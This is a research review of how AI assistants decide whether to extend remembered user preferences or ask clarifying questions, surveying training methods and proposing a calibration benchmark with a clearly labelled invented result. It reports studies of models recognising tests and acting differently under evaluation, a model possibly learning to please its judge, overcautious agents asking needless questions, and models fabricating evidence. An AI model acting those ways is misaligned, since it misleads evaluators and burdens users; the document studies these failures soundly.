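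Feng and colleagues tested their method on failures from a large commercial assistant, so the problem does occur in practice. Their method handled 73% of these cases entirely correctly, compared with 48% for a plain prompt and 13% for a prompt that told the model to judge whether each preference was relevant. They selected these cases because something had gone wrong, so the results don't show how common such failures are.

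*MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) took 1,000 preferences from real conversations between people and assistants, then tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, on open-ended questions about the same kind of subject in a different setting. Each model answered every question ten times. With a memory system, all ten answers were essentially the same in about 34% of cases, compared with 9.5% when the model read the full history and 6% when it had no memory. Tan and colleagues chose questions that normally get varied answers, and a narrower range of answers isn't necessarily a mistake. But the remembered preferences still affected answers in settings the users had not been talking about.

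## Why do assistants guess too readily, and can training change it?

The tests by Dey and colleagues showed that models can ask clarifying questions but tend not to unless told to. Researchers have looked for the reason in the ratings developers use to train models' replies, and in the tasks they use to train and test models.

### Ratings of single replies

In preference training, people rank several possible next replies to a conversation, and the model learns to write replies like the ones they preferred. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this teaches models to guess. A rater who sees only the next reply can't tell what a question would lead to, so a question like "Should clients get a greeting?" looks unfinished beside a complete email, even if the email is wrong.

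They call this speculation, and their experiments test only part of it. A scoring model trained on 3.8 million ratings of single replies was poor at predicting which clarifying questions would lead to the right answer. Such ratings evidently don't identify useful questions very well, but that doesn't show that raters prefer answers over clarifying questions.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues offer more direct evidence in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), though from models that are now old. They had GPT-3.5 continue human conversations about teaching, emotional support and charitable giving, and compared its messages with the people's own. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments such as "I see", which speakers use to check or show understanding. GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain any of these. Teachers asked for clarification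 in 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for GPT-3.5.

To find the cause, they trained a small model, Mistral 7B, first to imitate good answers and then on preferences. Imitation made no measurable difference. During preference training, the model agreed less and less with people about when to make each of these moves (correlations with training time were between −0.70 and −0.89). In the preference data, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

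Those preferences were synthetic, so they are weak evidence about human raters. The model's follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages, but its acknowledgments rose from 12.1% to 19.1%, so it mostly got worse at judging when to use either. In a separate set of models trained on real human feedback, all three moves together became 7% to 12% less common.

In a study by Dey and colleagues, people who judged single replies seldom chose one that acted on an uncertain preference. Ratings of single replies can therefore favour questions over direct answers, at least when the uncertainty is clear from the conversation and one of the replies is a good question.

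### Tasks with nothing missing

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) point out in *When and What to Ask* that most benchmarks give the model a complete request and score only its final answer. A model developed on such tasks gains no points by asking. If nobody is there to answer, a question scores 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average. If the benchmark subtracted 10 points for a wrong answer, the same guess would average −8.9 points.

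Assistants may guess more because they have no user to question during training than because they are rewarded for finishing. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents that could question a simulated user. When the reward ignored how the agent asked, it asked an average of 4.65 questions per task instead of guessing, though only about half of them were good.

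### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang and colleagues address this by rating a clarifying question only after the user has answered it. They used factual questions that people might mean in different ways, and simulated one user for each acceptable answer. The model asks its clarifying question, each simulated user replies, and the model then answers each user. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. Answering directly is scored the same way, but without the exchange, and is preferred in a tie so that the model doesn't learn to ask questions that don't help.

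The email case would have one simulated user for each of the three scopes. A draft that greets the client satisfies two of these users. Asking about clients first scores higher because it satisfies all three.

Llama 3 8B scored 24.8 out of 100 for how well its answers matched what users expected when it answered directly. When it always asked a question first, it scored 30.9 after training on ratings of single replies and 36.5 after training on the answers that followed the questions.

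The models learned what to ask better than when to ask. A version that could choose whether to ask did so 57% of the time and scored only 29.1. Llama 2's choices matched 53.7% of people's labels of which questions were ambiguous, hardly better than the 52.1% for choosing at random.

Asking clarifying questions also raised Llama 3's score on questions with only one answer, from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when the original question is unambiguous. But the simulated user knew the answer. The researchers discarded replies that stated it, but the remaining replies may still have contained hints.

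### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces CIGAsk, a method that treats the two skills separately. In one example, a company's accounts give figures for both 2018 and 2019, and a user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" One model replies, "Could you provide more context?", gets only a rephrased question, and answers wrongly. CIGAsk asks which period the user means, learns that it is 2019, and gives the right figure.

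To reward how the model asks, CIGAsk uses a frozen copy of the model. It compares how probable the copy finds the correct answer *y** with and without the user's reply *u*, given the rest of the conversation *h*:

$$\text{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h, u) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h)$$

The model's reward for the question is 0.3 times this amount. If the user's reply raised the probability of the correct email from one third to 0.9, the reward would be about 0.3. A vague question that left the probability at one third would get no reward.

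A second reward, paid at the end of the conversation, concerns when the model asks.

| | Model asks | Model answers at once |
|---|---|---|
| ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The model also earns a reward for the quality of its final answer. The next table shows how removing parts of the reward affected Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables.

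| Rewards used besides the final answer | Answer score (0 to 1) | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| only how to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| only when to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Before this training, the model had learned to imitate examples of good clarifying conversations, but it never asked any questions. Prompting the untrained model didn't work either. One prompt made it ask for clarification on every question, and another made it ask more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones.

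Only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so about six in ten of CIGAsk's clarifying questions would be unnecessary, even though it asks them for only 26.0% of the clear questions. Out of 1,000 questions, it would seek clarification on 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones.

The reward used to teach the model when to ask may be partly responsible. If *a* is the probability that a request is ambiguous, the average reward is 0.3*a* − 0.3(1 − *a*) for asking and −0.3*a* for answering, so asking is better whenever *a* is above one third. If a direct answer to a clear request had a reward of +0.3 instead of 0, the threshold would be one half. But the reward can't be the whole explanation, because another model trained with the same recipe, Gemma 2 9B, asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of the clear ones.

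The learned habit also seems to depend on the training data. On NQ Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, the model trained on PACIFIC asked for clarification only 9.4% of the time. Li and colleagues describe this as conservative and targeted, but Zhang and colleagues report that annotators found about 56% of such questions ambiguous, so the model probably asked far too rarely. When the researchers used the same method to train a model on ambiguous questions from the same source, it got 51.1% right, compared with 10.9% after imitation alone.

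### Training with a checklist

Zhao and colleagues give the model more precise feedback on what it failed to ask. A language model takes a complete question, removes important details or makes them vague, and writes a checklist of what is missing. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" The checklist includes the patient's age, his medical history and how suddenly the pain began.

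A larger model plays the user, reveals only what the trained model asks for, and assigns the rewards.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| answers before the last turn | −2.0 |
| asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| asks about some of the checklist | +0.8 |
| asks about all of it | +1.0 |
| answers correctly on the last turn | +1.0 |
| answers wrongly on the last turn | −1.0 |
| is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

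On AskBench, the benchmark they built in the same way, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on incomplete questions from 33.2% to 61.5%. After training, the model obtained every missing detail before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far stronger model, answered 56.7% of the questions correctly but obtained all the details in only 12.4% of cases. It evidently guessed well, but that would not help a patient whose details it guessed wrongly.

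The trained model also asked about tasks that were already clear. On another benchmark, IN3, it answered clear tasks directly 62.5% of the time, down from 100%. A second version, trained on questions containing false claims, did so 50% of the time. Every score for clear tasks is a multiple of 12.5%, so there may have been only eight such tasks. Still, a drop would be expected, because the rewards penalize every early answer and the training questions had all been made incomplete or misleading, so the model never practiced answering at once when it should. C3PO, the method for limiting how far feedback spreads, avoided a similar problem by including requests that the feedback didn't cover.

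The rewards also depend only on the latest question, so the model can earn the same points again by repeating itself. The second version asked at least one unnecessary question in 46.3% of conversations about false claims.

Some of the other gains are too large for better questions to explain. When the second version answered complete, graduate-level science questions without asking anything, its accuracy was 78.1%, up from 30.9% before training. Learning to correct false claims shouldn't teach a small model that much science. The same judge supplied the training rewards and the benchmark scores, so the model may have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. However, Zhao and colleagues compared some of the judge's decisions with those of other judges and found that its verdicts on final answers seemed stable.

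### Questions that are easy to answer

Sun and colleagues' method also accounts for the user's effort. They took complete descriptions of programming and web research tasks and made them vague, cutting the average programming request from 194 words to 11. A simulated user had the full version and a preference about the assistant's questions, such as wanting only one at a time or only multiple choice.

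The agent earned one reward for completing the task and another for how it asked questions. It gained 0.05 if the user could answer all its questions from the full description. It lost 0.1 for each question the user had to think about but couldn't answer, and 0.5 for each one that required extra work, such as reading through code. It also gained 0.05 for following the user's preference about questions and lost points for violating it.

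The table compares Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, before and after training. "Easy for the user" is the share of sessions that demanded little effort from the user. A session did not count as easy if the agent gave a wrong answer to a vague request without asking anything. "Preference followed" counts only sessions where the agent asked a question.

| Agent | Programming: task score | Programming: easy for the user | Programming: preference followed | Research: task score | Research: easy for the user | Research: preference followed |
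|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% | 18.2 | 37.6% | 64.8% |
| trained on the task alone | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% | 25.5 | 39.6% | 48.2% |
| trained on all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% | 26.6 | 47.7% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6% | 13.0% | 22.5 | 43.2% | 71.4% |

Training on the task alone made the agent worse at following preferences but hardly changed how much effort it required from the user. Adding the two other rewards improved both without much effect on the task score. The trained agent also learned to ask more about vague requests while still seldom asking about precise ones. On full programming tasks, which it hadn't trained on, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% with vague requests but fell from 55.8% to about 53% with precise ones.

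The improvement carried over to eight preferences that the agent had not seen in training, such as asking questions in Italian or without commas. These test whether the agent can follow a new rule about the form of its questions, but not whether it can work out how widely a habit applies, which is the email assistant's problem.

### Simulated users and real ones

All these methods rely on a simulated user, so a model can learn that user's peculiarities. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, warn that if the simulated user reveals everything in reply to a vague question such as "Can you tell me more?", the model earns a high reward without learning to ask anything specific. Their simulator therefore gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

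In one study, researchers trained a small model on retail tasks to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent. The agent's success rate rose from 16.5% to 18.3% on new retail tasks, and from 14.3% to 17.3% on airline tasks, which were unlike those in training. Training on a language model's ratings of each question gave the same result on retail tasks, but success on airline tasks fell to 8.0%. There were only 50 airline tasks, so these differences are uncertain, but the drop suggests that a language model can rate a question highly even when it is of little use.

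Wrong answers from the simulated user also harm training. When CIGAsk replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulator, the replies matched the user's supposed intention in only one of eight cases checked. For example, if the intention was the change from the first quarter to the second, the simulator might answer "Fiscal Year 2019". The assistant trained with it asked for clarification on only 46.2% of ambiguous questions, because good clarifying questions often went unrewarded. A 7-billion-parameter simulator worked almost as well as GPT-4o.

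Sun and colleagues' agent did about as well with four other simulators as with the one used in training. They also tested three agents with 33 people who had programming experience, on 100 tasks per agent. People rated the trained agent 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. Training raised the share of problems it solved only from 70% to 71%, so people probably preferred how it communicated. They said it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of sessions.

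But it asked something in 98% of sessions, and some people complained that it asked too many questions or that its questions were too general or repeated. It could also get stuck when they didn't have the details it asked for. In the simulation, it had almost stopped asking questions that required extra work to answer, but with real people it asked more of these than the other agents did. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulator's poor estimates of effort. Participants could see the full problem description and the correct solution, so an ordinary user would probably find its questions harder to answer.

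### What developers tell their models

Developers also give their models written guidance on unclear requests. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, and Askell and Carlsmith write that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though the behaviour may not always match it. They ask Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. They say helpfulness is more than naively following instructions, because it should reflect people's deeper intentions, and they don't want Claude to hedge everything.

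They generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, partly because a model may extrapolate too far from a rule. If developers train a model to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person, the model might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. A rule such as "always ask before acting" could have the same effect, since an assistant that asks about every greeting avoids blame for a wrong one by leaving the work to the user.

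OpenAI (2025) likewise lets the model judge when a question is appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling the real-world effects of their actions. OpenAI therefore often wants the model to guess, at least while the user can still correct the result.

The training methods don't teach this distinction. Their rewards for asking, like the one Dey and colleagues added, are the same whether a wrong assumption would spoil a draft or send a payment to the wrong account. Developers could change that by basing the penalty for a wrong guess on how much harm it would do and whether the user could undo it.

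## How could calibrated extrapolation be tested?

A developer who tied penalties to harm in this way would still need to test whether the assistant had improved. Many existing tests would help little because they check for only one of the two errors.

An agent's extrapolation is calibrated if, when it gives a 70% chance that a preference applies in each of many cases, users agree that it applies in about 70% of them. The agent should then use these estimates to decide whether to act, ask or keep its default. No published benchmark measures all of this with real users, but several supply parts of such a test. The design below is a proposal that nobody has run.

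### Examples, new cases and private verdicts

Researchers would first collect a few real examples from each user, such as the last three emails the user sent to teammates without a greeting. They would then write new tasks at increasing distance from those examples, such as an email to another teammate, a colleague outside the team, a client or a court. One way to measure distance is to count the features that distinguish the new recipient from the old ones. The colleague is outside the team, the client is also outside the company, and the court is also a stranger to the user. Researchers should fix this order before they see users' verdicts on the agent's choices. If they ranked the tasks by how often users endorsed those choices, endorsement would fall with distance by definition.

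Each user would then say whether her preference applies to each new case. She could answer yes, no or "I have no preference", and say how much a wrong choice would bother her. She should do this privately, before she sees what the agent did, because people easily accept a choice that isn't theirs. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) had 50 people pick the better of two AI replies. In 200 trials, they were then shown the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of the time, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. People probably pay more attention to their own email than to unfamiliar text, but a user who sees a finished draft could still adopt the agent's guess as her own preference.

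A test also needs the user herself to judge the results. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged replies from the viewpoint of an invented user. They agreed with each other 94% of the time on ordinary prompts, but only 40% when the prompts included that user's special requirements. The second figure is no better than chance, though it is based on few comparisons.

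The agent would see the examples and the new task, and state the probability that the preference applies. It would then act on the preference, ask or keep its default. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar procedure, in which an agent rates from 0 to 1 how much a request leaves open and must ask if the rating reaches a threshold. The proposed test would instead let the agent choose, so that researchers could see whether its choice fits its stated probability. If it asked a question that covered the case, it would get the user's recorded verdict. A vague question would carry the same penalty but get no verdict.

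### What existing benchmarks supply

The closest precedent is *ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026), a benchmark built from three months of real conversations between two people and their assistants. Yang and Liu looked for corrections and requests that expressed a lasting preference about how to do a piece of work. For example, one user said that a product analysis should look at who uses the product and how, instead of dividing up the market. Six weeks later, the same user asked about a different product without repeating the preference. The person who held the preference decided whether it applied to the later task.

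Yang and Liu kept only the 66 cases where the preference applied, so their benchmark can't detect over-extrapolation. All three models they tested did worse when told to apply the preference only if it was relevant than when told to apply it always. Caution could only lower the score in these cases, so this result doesn't count against it. The proposed test would also keep the cases where the user says the preference doesn't apply.

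Such a test should also record how often the model fabricates evidence. Yang and Liu found that the share of answers with fabricated evidence rose from 5.8% to 10.1% when the models could read the earlier conversation. In one kind of failure, the model invented specific evidence because the user had asked for it earlier.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is a better example of how to collect judgments from a larger group. In it, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions, one written with their stored memories and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. But they judged whole answers, which also differed in length and layout, and didn't say whether a particular preference applied.

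*PairPref* supplies the negative cases, since the preference fits only one of the two situations in each of its 1,227 pairs. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market, but in one of the situations has only enough credit left for coffee from an urn. The score is how often a model uses the preference where it fits minus how often it uses it where it doesn't, so always using it and never using it both score zero. The situations are very clear, though, and two people who checked a sample of 200 pairs agreed on 99% of the judgments about whether the preference applied. A test of calibration also needs cases on which users differ, because an agent could get all the clear ones right by reporting only probabilities of 0 and 1.

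*Ask, Relax, or Act?* uses matched tasks in which a question is necessary in one version and pointless in the other. Exact calculations determine which version needs the question, so no model has to judge the answers. GPT-6 Astra made 321 errors in 4,320 tasks. In 303 of them, it could have acted but asked a question or proposed a change instead, or gave an unreadable answer. A test that only rewarded questions would have missed nearly all of these.

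Other benchmarks show how to measure the burden on the user. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) records how many turns an assistant needs before its answer satisfies every hidden preference. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores habits such as asking for too many confirmations separately from success at the task. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) distinguishes questions about standing rules from questions about the current task. The email assistant needs that distinction too, because an answer about clients in general is more useful than an answer about one email.

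### Changing one thing at a time

To find out why an agent extrapolates too far, researchers would change one part of the situation at a time. The table shows how a calibrated agent should respond. As before, *L* is the harm from wrongly leaving out a greeting and *c* is the burden of a question. The probabilities are examples, and *L* is 10 and *c* is 0.5 unless the table lists other values.

| What changes | Chance that the preference covers the recipient | What the agent should do |
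|---|---|---|
| the agent sees more messages to teammates that merely came up | unchanged for clients | the same as before |
| one of the messages without a greeting went to a client | higher for other clients | ask or extend more readily |
| the user picked the messages to teach and left out clients | lower for clients | keep the greeting more often |
| a missing greeting does more harm (*L* rises from 0.4 to 10) | unchanged at 0.9 | ask instead of acting |
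| the user reads the draft and catches nine in ten missing greetings | unchanged at 0.7 | act instead of asking |
| a question takes less effort (*c* falls from 0.5 to 0.05) | unchanged at 0.3 | ask instead of keeping the greeting |
| the agent reads its own note instead of a transcript | unchanged, if the note is accurate | the same as before |

The first three changes and the last concern the agent's beliefs, while the others should affect only its decision. An agent confuses beliefs with decisions if it reports a lower probability because an error would have serious consequences.

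To study teaching, researchers would have to assign users at random to two groups. Each user in one group would choose three emails to teach the assistant, and the researchers would take the three most recent emails from each user in the other group. They could then compare users from both groups whose examples all went to teammates. Researchers can't just relabel the same three emails as a lesson, because the label wouldn't change what the user wants, and an agent that responded correctly to it would only look worse.

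It is also hard to change the stakes without changing something else. An email about ending a contract matters more than one about a delivery, but the user may also want the contract email to be more formal. Researchers could keep the email the same and tell the agent how many points it would lose for an error. In tests of memory, they should include a run with no examples, as Liang and colleagues did, to see what the agent assumes about everybody.

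### An invented result

Suppose 100 users have each given a verdict on all four recipients, and the agent has reported high probabilities throughout. A missing greeting has a loss of 10 in every case, and asking a question has a loss of 0.5. The last three columns show the average value of each choice, given how many users endorsed the extension.

| New email to | Agent's probability | Users who endorse | Excess | Act | Ask | Keep the default |
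|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| another teammate | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.23 | **0.43** | 0 |
| a colleague outside the team | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −2.30 | **0.20** | 0 |
| a client | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −5.60 | −0.10 | **0** |
| a court | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −8.90 | −0.40 | **0** |

The agent's probability falls with distance, but far too slowly. On average, it exceeds the users' endorsement by 0.34. In a test that included only teammates, the agent would have appeared almost perfectly calibrated.

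The best choice is to ask about the teammate and the colleague and to greet the client and the court, which is worth 0.158 per case on average. An agent that always acts does worse than this by 4.30 per case, one that never extends the preference by 0.158, and one that always asks by 0.125.

A hundred users are enough to detect the larger errors. If 70 of them endorse an extension, the 95% margin of error is about 0.09, so the excess of 0.20 for the colleague would be detectable but the 0.02 for the teammate would not. Ten verdicts from each of ten users would be much less informative, because verdicts from the same person tend to be correlated.

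### Why probabilities and decisions need separate scores

The Brier score measures how good the probabilities are. If *p* is the agent's probability in a case, and *y* is 1 if the user endorses the extension and 0 if she doesn't, then over *N* cases

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect, and an agent that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25. If a share *q* of users endorse an extension and the agent reports *p* for all of them, its expected score is

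$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is the agent's error, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. The second term comes from differences among users, and the agent can reduce it only by telling those users apart.

Another common measure, expected calibration error, groups cases by the agent's stated probability and averages the gaps between that probability and the actual rate. This can hide large errors at particular distances. An agent that reported 0.53 for everyone, the average endorsement in the invented result, would have almost no expected calibration error, but its probability would be 0.40 too low for teammates and 0.43 too high for courts. For extrapolation, researchers should therefore report the gap at each distance, including its sign.

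The next table scores four agents on the invented result. Three of them choose whichever option is best according to their own probabilities.

| Agent | Brier score | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|
| overconfident, acts every time | 0.33 | 4.30 |
| overconfident, but chooses by its own probabilities | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| reports 0.53 every time | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| reports the true rate at each distance | 0.15 | 0 |

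The first two agents have the same beliefs, but the first loses 34 times as much as the second. Most of its loss comes from acting at probabilities of 0.80 to 0.95, where an agent with *L* = 10 should ask. But a good decision doesn't prove that the probabilities are sound. If *L* were 2, an agent should act above 0.75, so the second agent would act in all four cases and lose 0.65 per case.

Real models show the same split. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let ten models answer or skip exam questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. The models kept answering almost everything, even when their stated confidence meant they should skip. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score, rescaled for the size of the penalty, was −0.54. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct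 rule to the model's stated confidence, its score rose to −0.09. A developer who sees this pattern can leave the decision to ordinary code, but that won't be enough if the probabilities are wrong.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often each model's choice fitted its own confidence, but an overconfident model can score well on this measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the choice that fitted its confidence 62% of the time, against 12% for a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, even though Gemini's confidence was much further from its actual accuracy. Its confidence was high on nearly every question, so answering nearly all of them counted as consistent. The decision score should therefore depend on what users endorsed, not on the agent's confidence.

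An agent's actions may also be poor evidence of its beliefs. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence was more closely related to whether it would commit to an answer than to whether the answer was right. A model may report 0.95 confidence because it has already decided to leave out the greeting.

### Simulated users

Most of the benchmarks have a language model play the user, which is much cheaper than using real people. But the scope of a simulated user's preferences is either written down by their author or assumed by the model, so the test would measure whether the agent agrees with another model about how far people's habits extend.

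Simulated users also behave differently from real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. On a scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators gave all the information at once and seldom seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, while people were more likely to object. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users.

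In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate could vary by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulators resembled real users least when those users spoke Indian English or African American Vernacular English. Researchers could still use simulators to find faults in the test before recruiting people, but not to judge how well an agent performs.

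### Users who change their minds

Real users are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 of their comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

Suppose each verdict has the same chance of matching the user's settled preference, and users who don't repeat a choice have reversed it. If users repeated their choices 68% of the time, each verdict would be right 80% of the time. About 20% of users would then endorse an extension even if none really wanted it, and only 80% would if all of them did. An agent that knew every user's settled preference and reported probabilities of 1 or 0 would therefore look badly overconfident.

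Judging whether an email needs a greeting is probably easier than comparing two long answers, so verdicts in the proposed test should be steadier. Researchers should check this by repeating some cases after a few days. They could also have some users write the new email themselves and see whether those users include a greeting. If a user's verdicts on a case keep changing, neither choice is likely to bother her much, so the decision score should give that case less weight.

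### Agents that recognize a test

An agent that knows researchers are counting its questions may ask more questions than it would in ordinary use, and many models could tell that they were being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The study measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, but not whether they think about it unprompted or act differently.

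The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of the others. But tasks that look like tests may differ in other ways. One model suspected that the correct answer was to refuse, but carried out the dangerous instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognized the evaluation.

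An agent could easily tell that the proposed test is a test, because users seldom ask an assistant for the probability that they want a greeting. Researchers should therefore run every case twice, in separate sessions, and ask for a probability in only one. If the agent asks the user more questions in the session with the probability request, its decisions there are a poor guide to ordinary use. Instructions about the format of the answer can also affect the results. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, GPT-6 Astra made both decisions correctly in 77% of one set of matched pairs, and in 98% when the instructions spelled out what its answer had to contain.

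### Unreliable model judges

Code can check whether an email follows the user's stated preference for or against a greeting. Preferences about tone or depth are harder to check, so most researchers have a language model judge the answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, users with a clear preference chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, while two automatic judges chose it 67% and 81% of the time. A developer who relied on such judges would train the assistant to over-personalize.

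*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether models can judge how well an answer uses a preference. It contains 403 scenarios in which earlier information about a user still applies, carries over to a related task or no longer applies. In one, a user who wanted only online options later accepts a mix of online and in-person ones. Each scenario has a good answer and a faulty one. The model being tested reads the whole conversation and one of the answers, then decides whether the answer uses the earlier information correctly, too little or too much.

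Two people and several models judged the same 100 scenarios. The table leaves out a third kind of error, in which an answer prioritizes the wrong piece of information.

| Judge | Recognized too little use | Recognized too much use | Flagged good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| people (average) | 94.4% | 56.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 11.0% |
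| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |

The models often detected a fault but got its direction wrong. In the full benchmark, they classified 26.6% of the answers that used too little information as using too much. In a test of extrapolation, this error could lead a developer to make an overcautious agent even more cautious, because the judge would report about 27 of every 100 failures to extend a preference as over-extrapolation. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly, so the models' main difficulty was deciding how much the information should count.

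People were no better than some of the models at recognizing when an answer used a preference too much, although they wrongly flagged far fewer good answers. They were strangers reading about invented users, and may not have considered every unnecessary use of a preference a mistake. When they decided how much each piece of information should matter, their final judgments matched the benchmark's in 86.3% of cases. These results are another reason to have users judge the answers themselves.

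The judges are older models, and newer ones may do better. Researchers who can't avoid a model judge could show it two answers at once. Liu and colleagues found that judges picked the good answer 89% of the time when they saw it beside the faulty one. But the judge's choice doesn't show which way the faulty answer went wrong, and researchers who already have a good answer have little need for a judge.

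### What would count against the test

The most damaging result would be that good scores don't carry over to ordinary use. Suppose two assistants serve similar groups of users for a month, and one scored much higher on the test. If its users correct it as often as the other's users do, and are as annoyed by its questions, the test measured something other than calibrated extrapolation.

The design would also fail if users' second verdicts agreed with their first no more often than chance, because the agent would have nothing stable to predict. If verdicts were stable but endorsement didn't fall with distance, the researchers would have chosen the wrong measure of distance. They could try another, but they would have to test it on new users, because if they kept trying measures on the same users, one could eventually fit by chance.

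An agent might also succeed without learning anything from the examples. In the invented result, an agent that knew only how many people skip greetings with each kind of recipient would have no excess at any distance, no loss, and a Brier score of 0.15. Only an agent that could tell users apart would have a better score. Researchers can check whether an agent uses the examples by replacing them with another user's. If its Brier score is just as good, it knows what people usually want but hasn't learned anything about this user.
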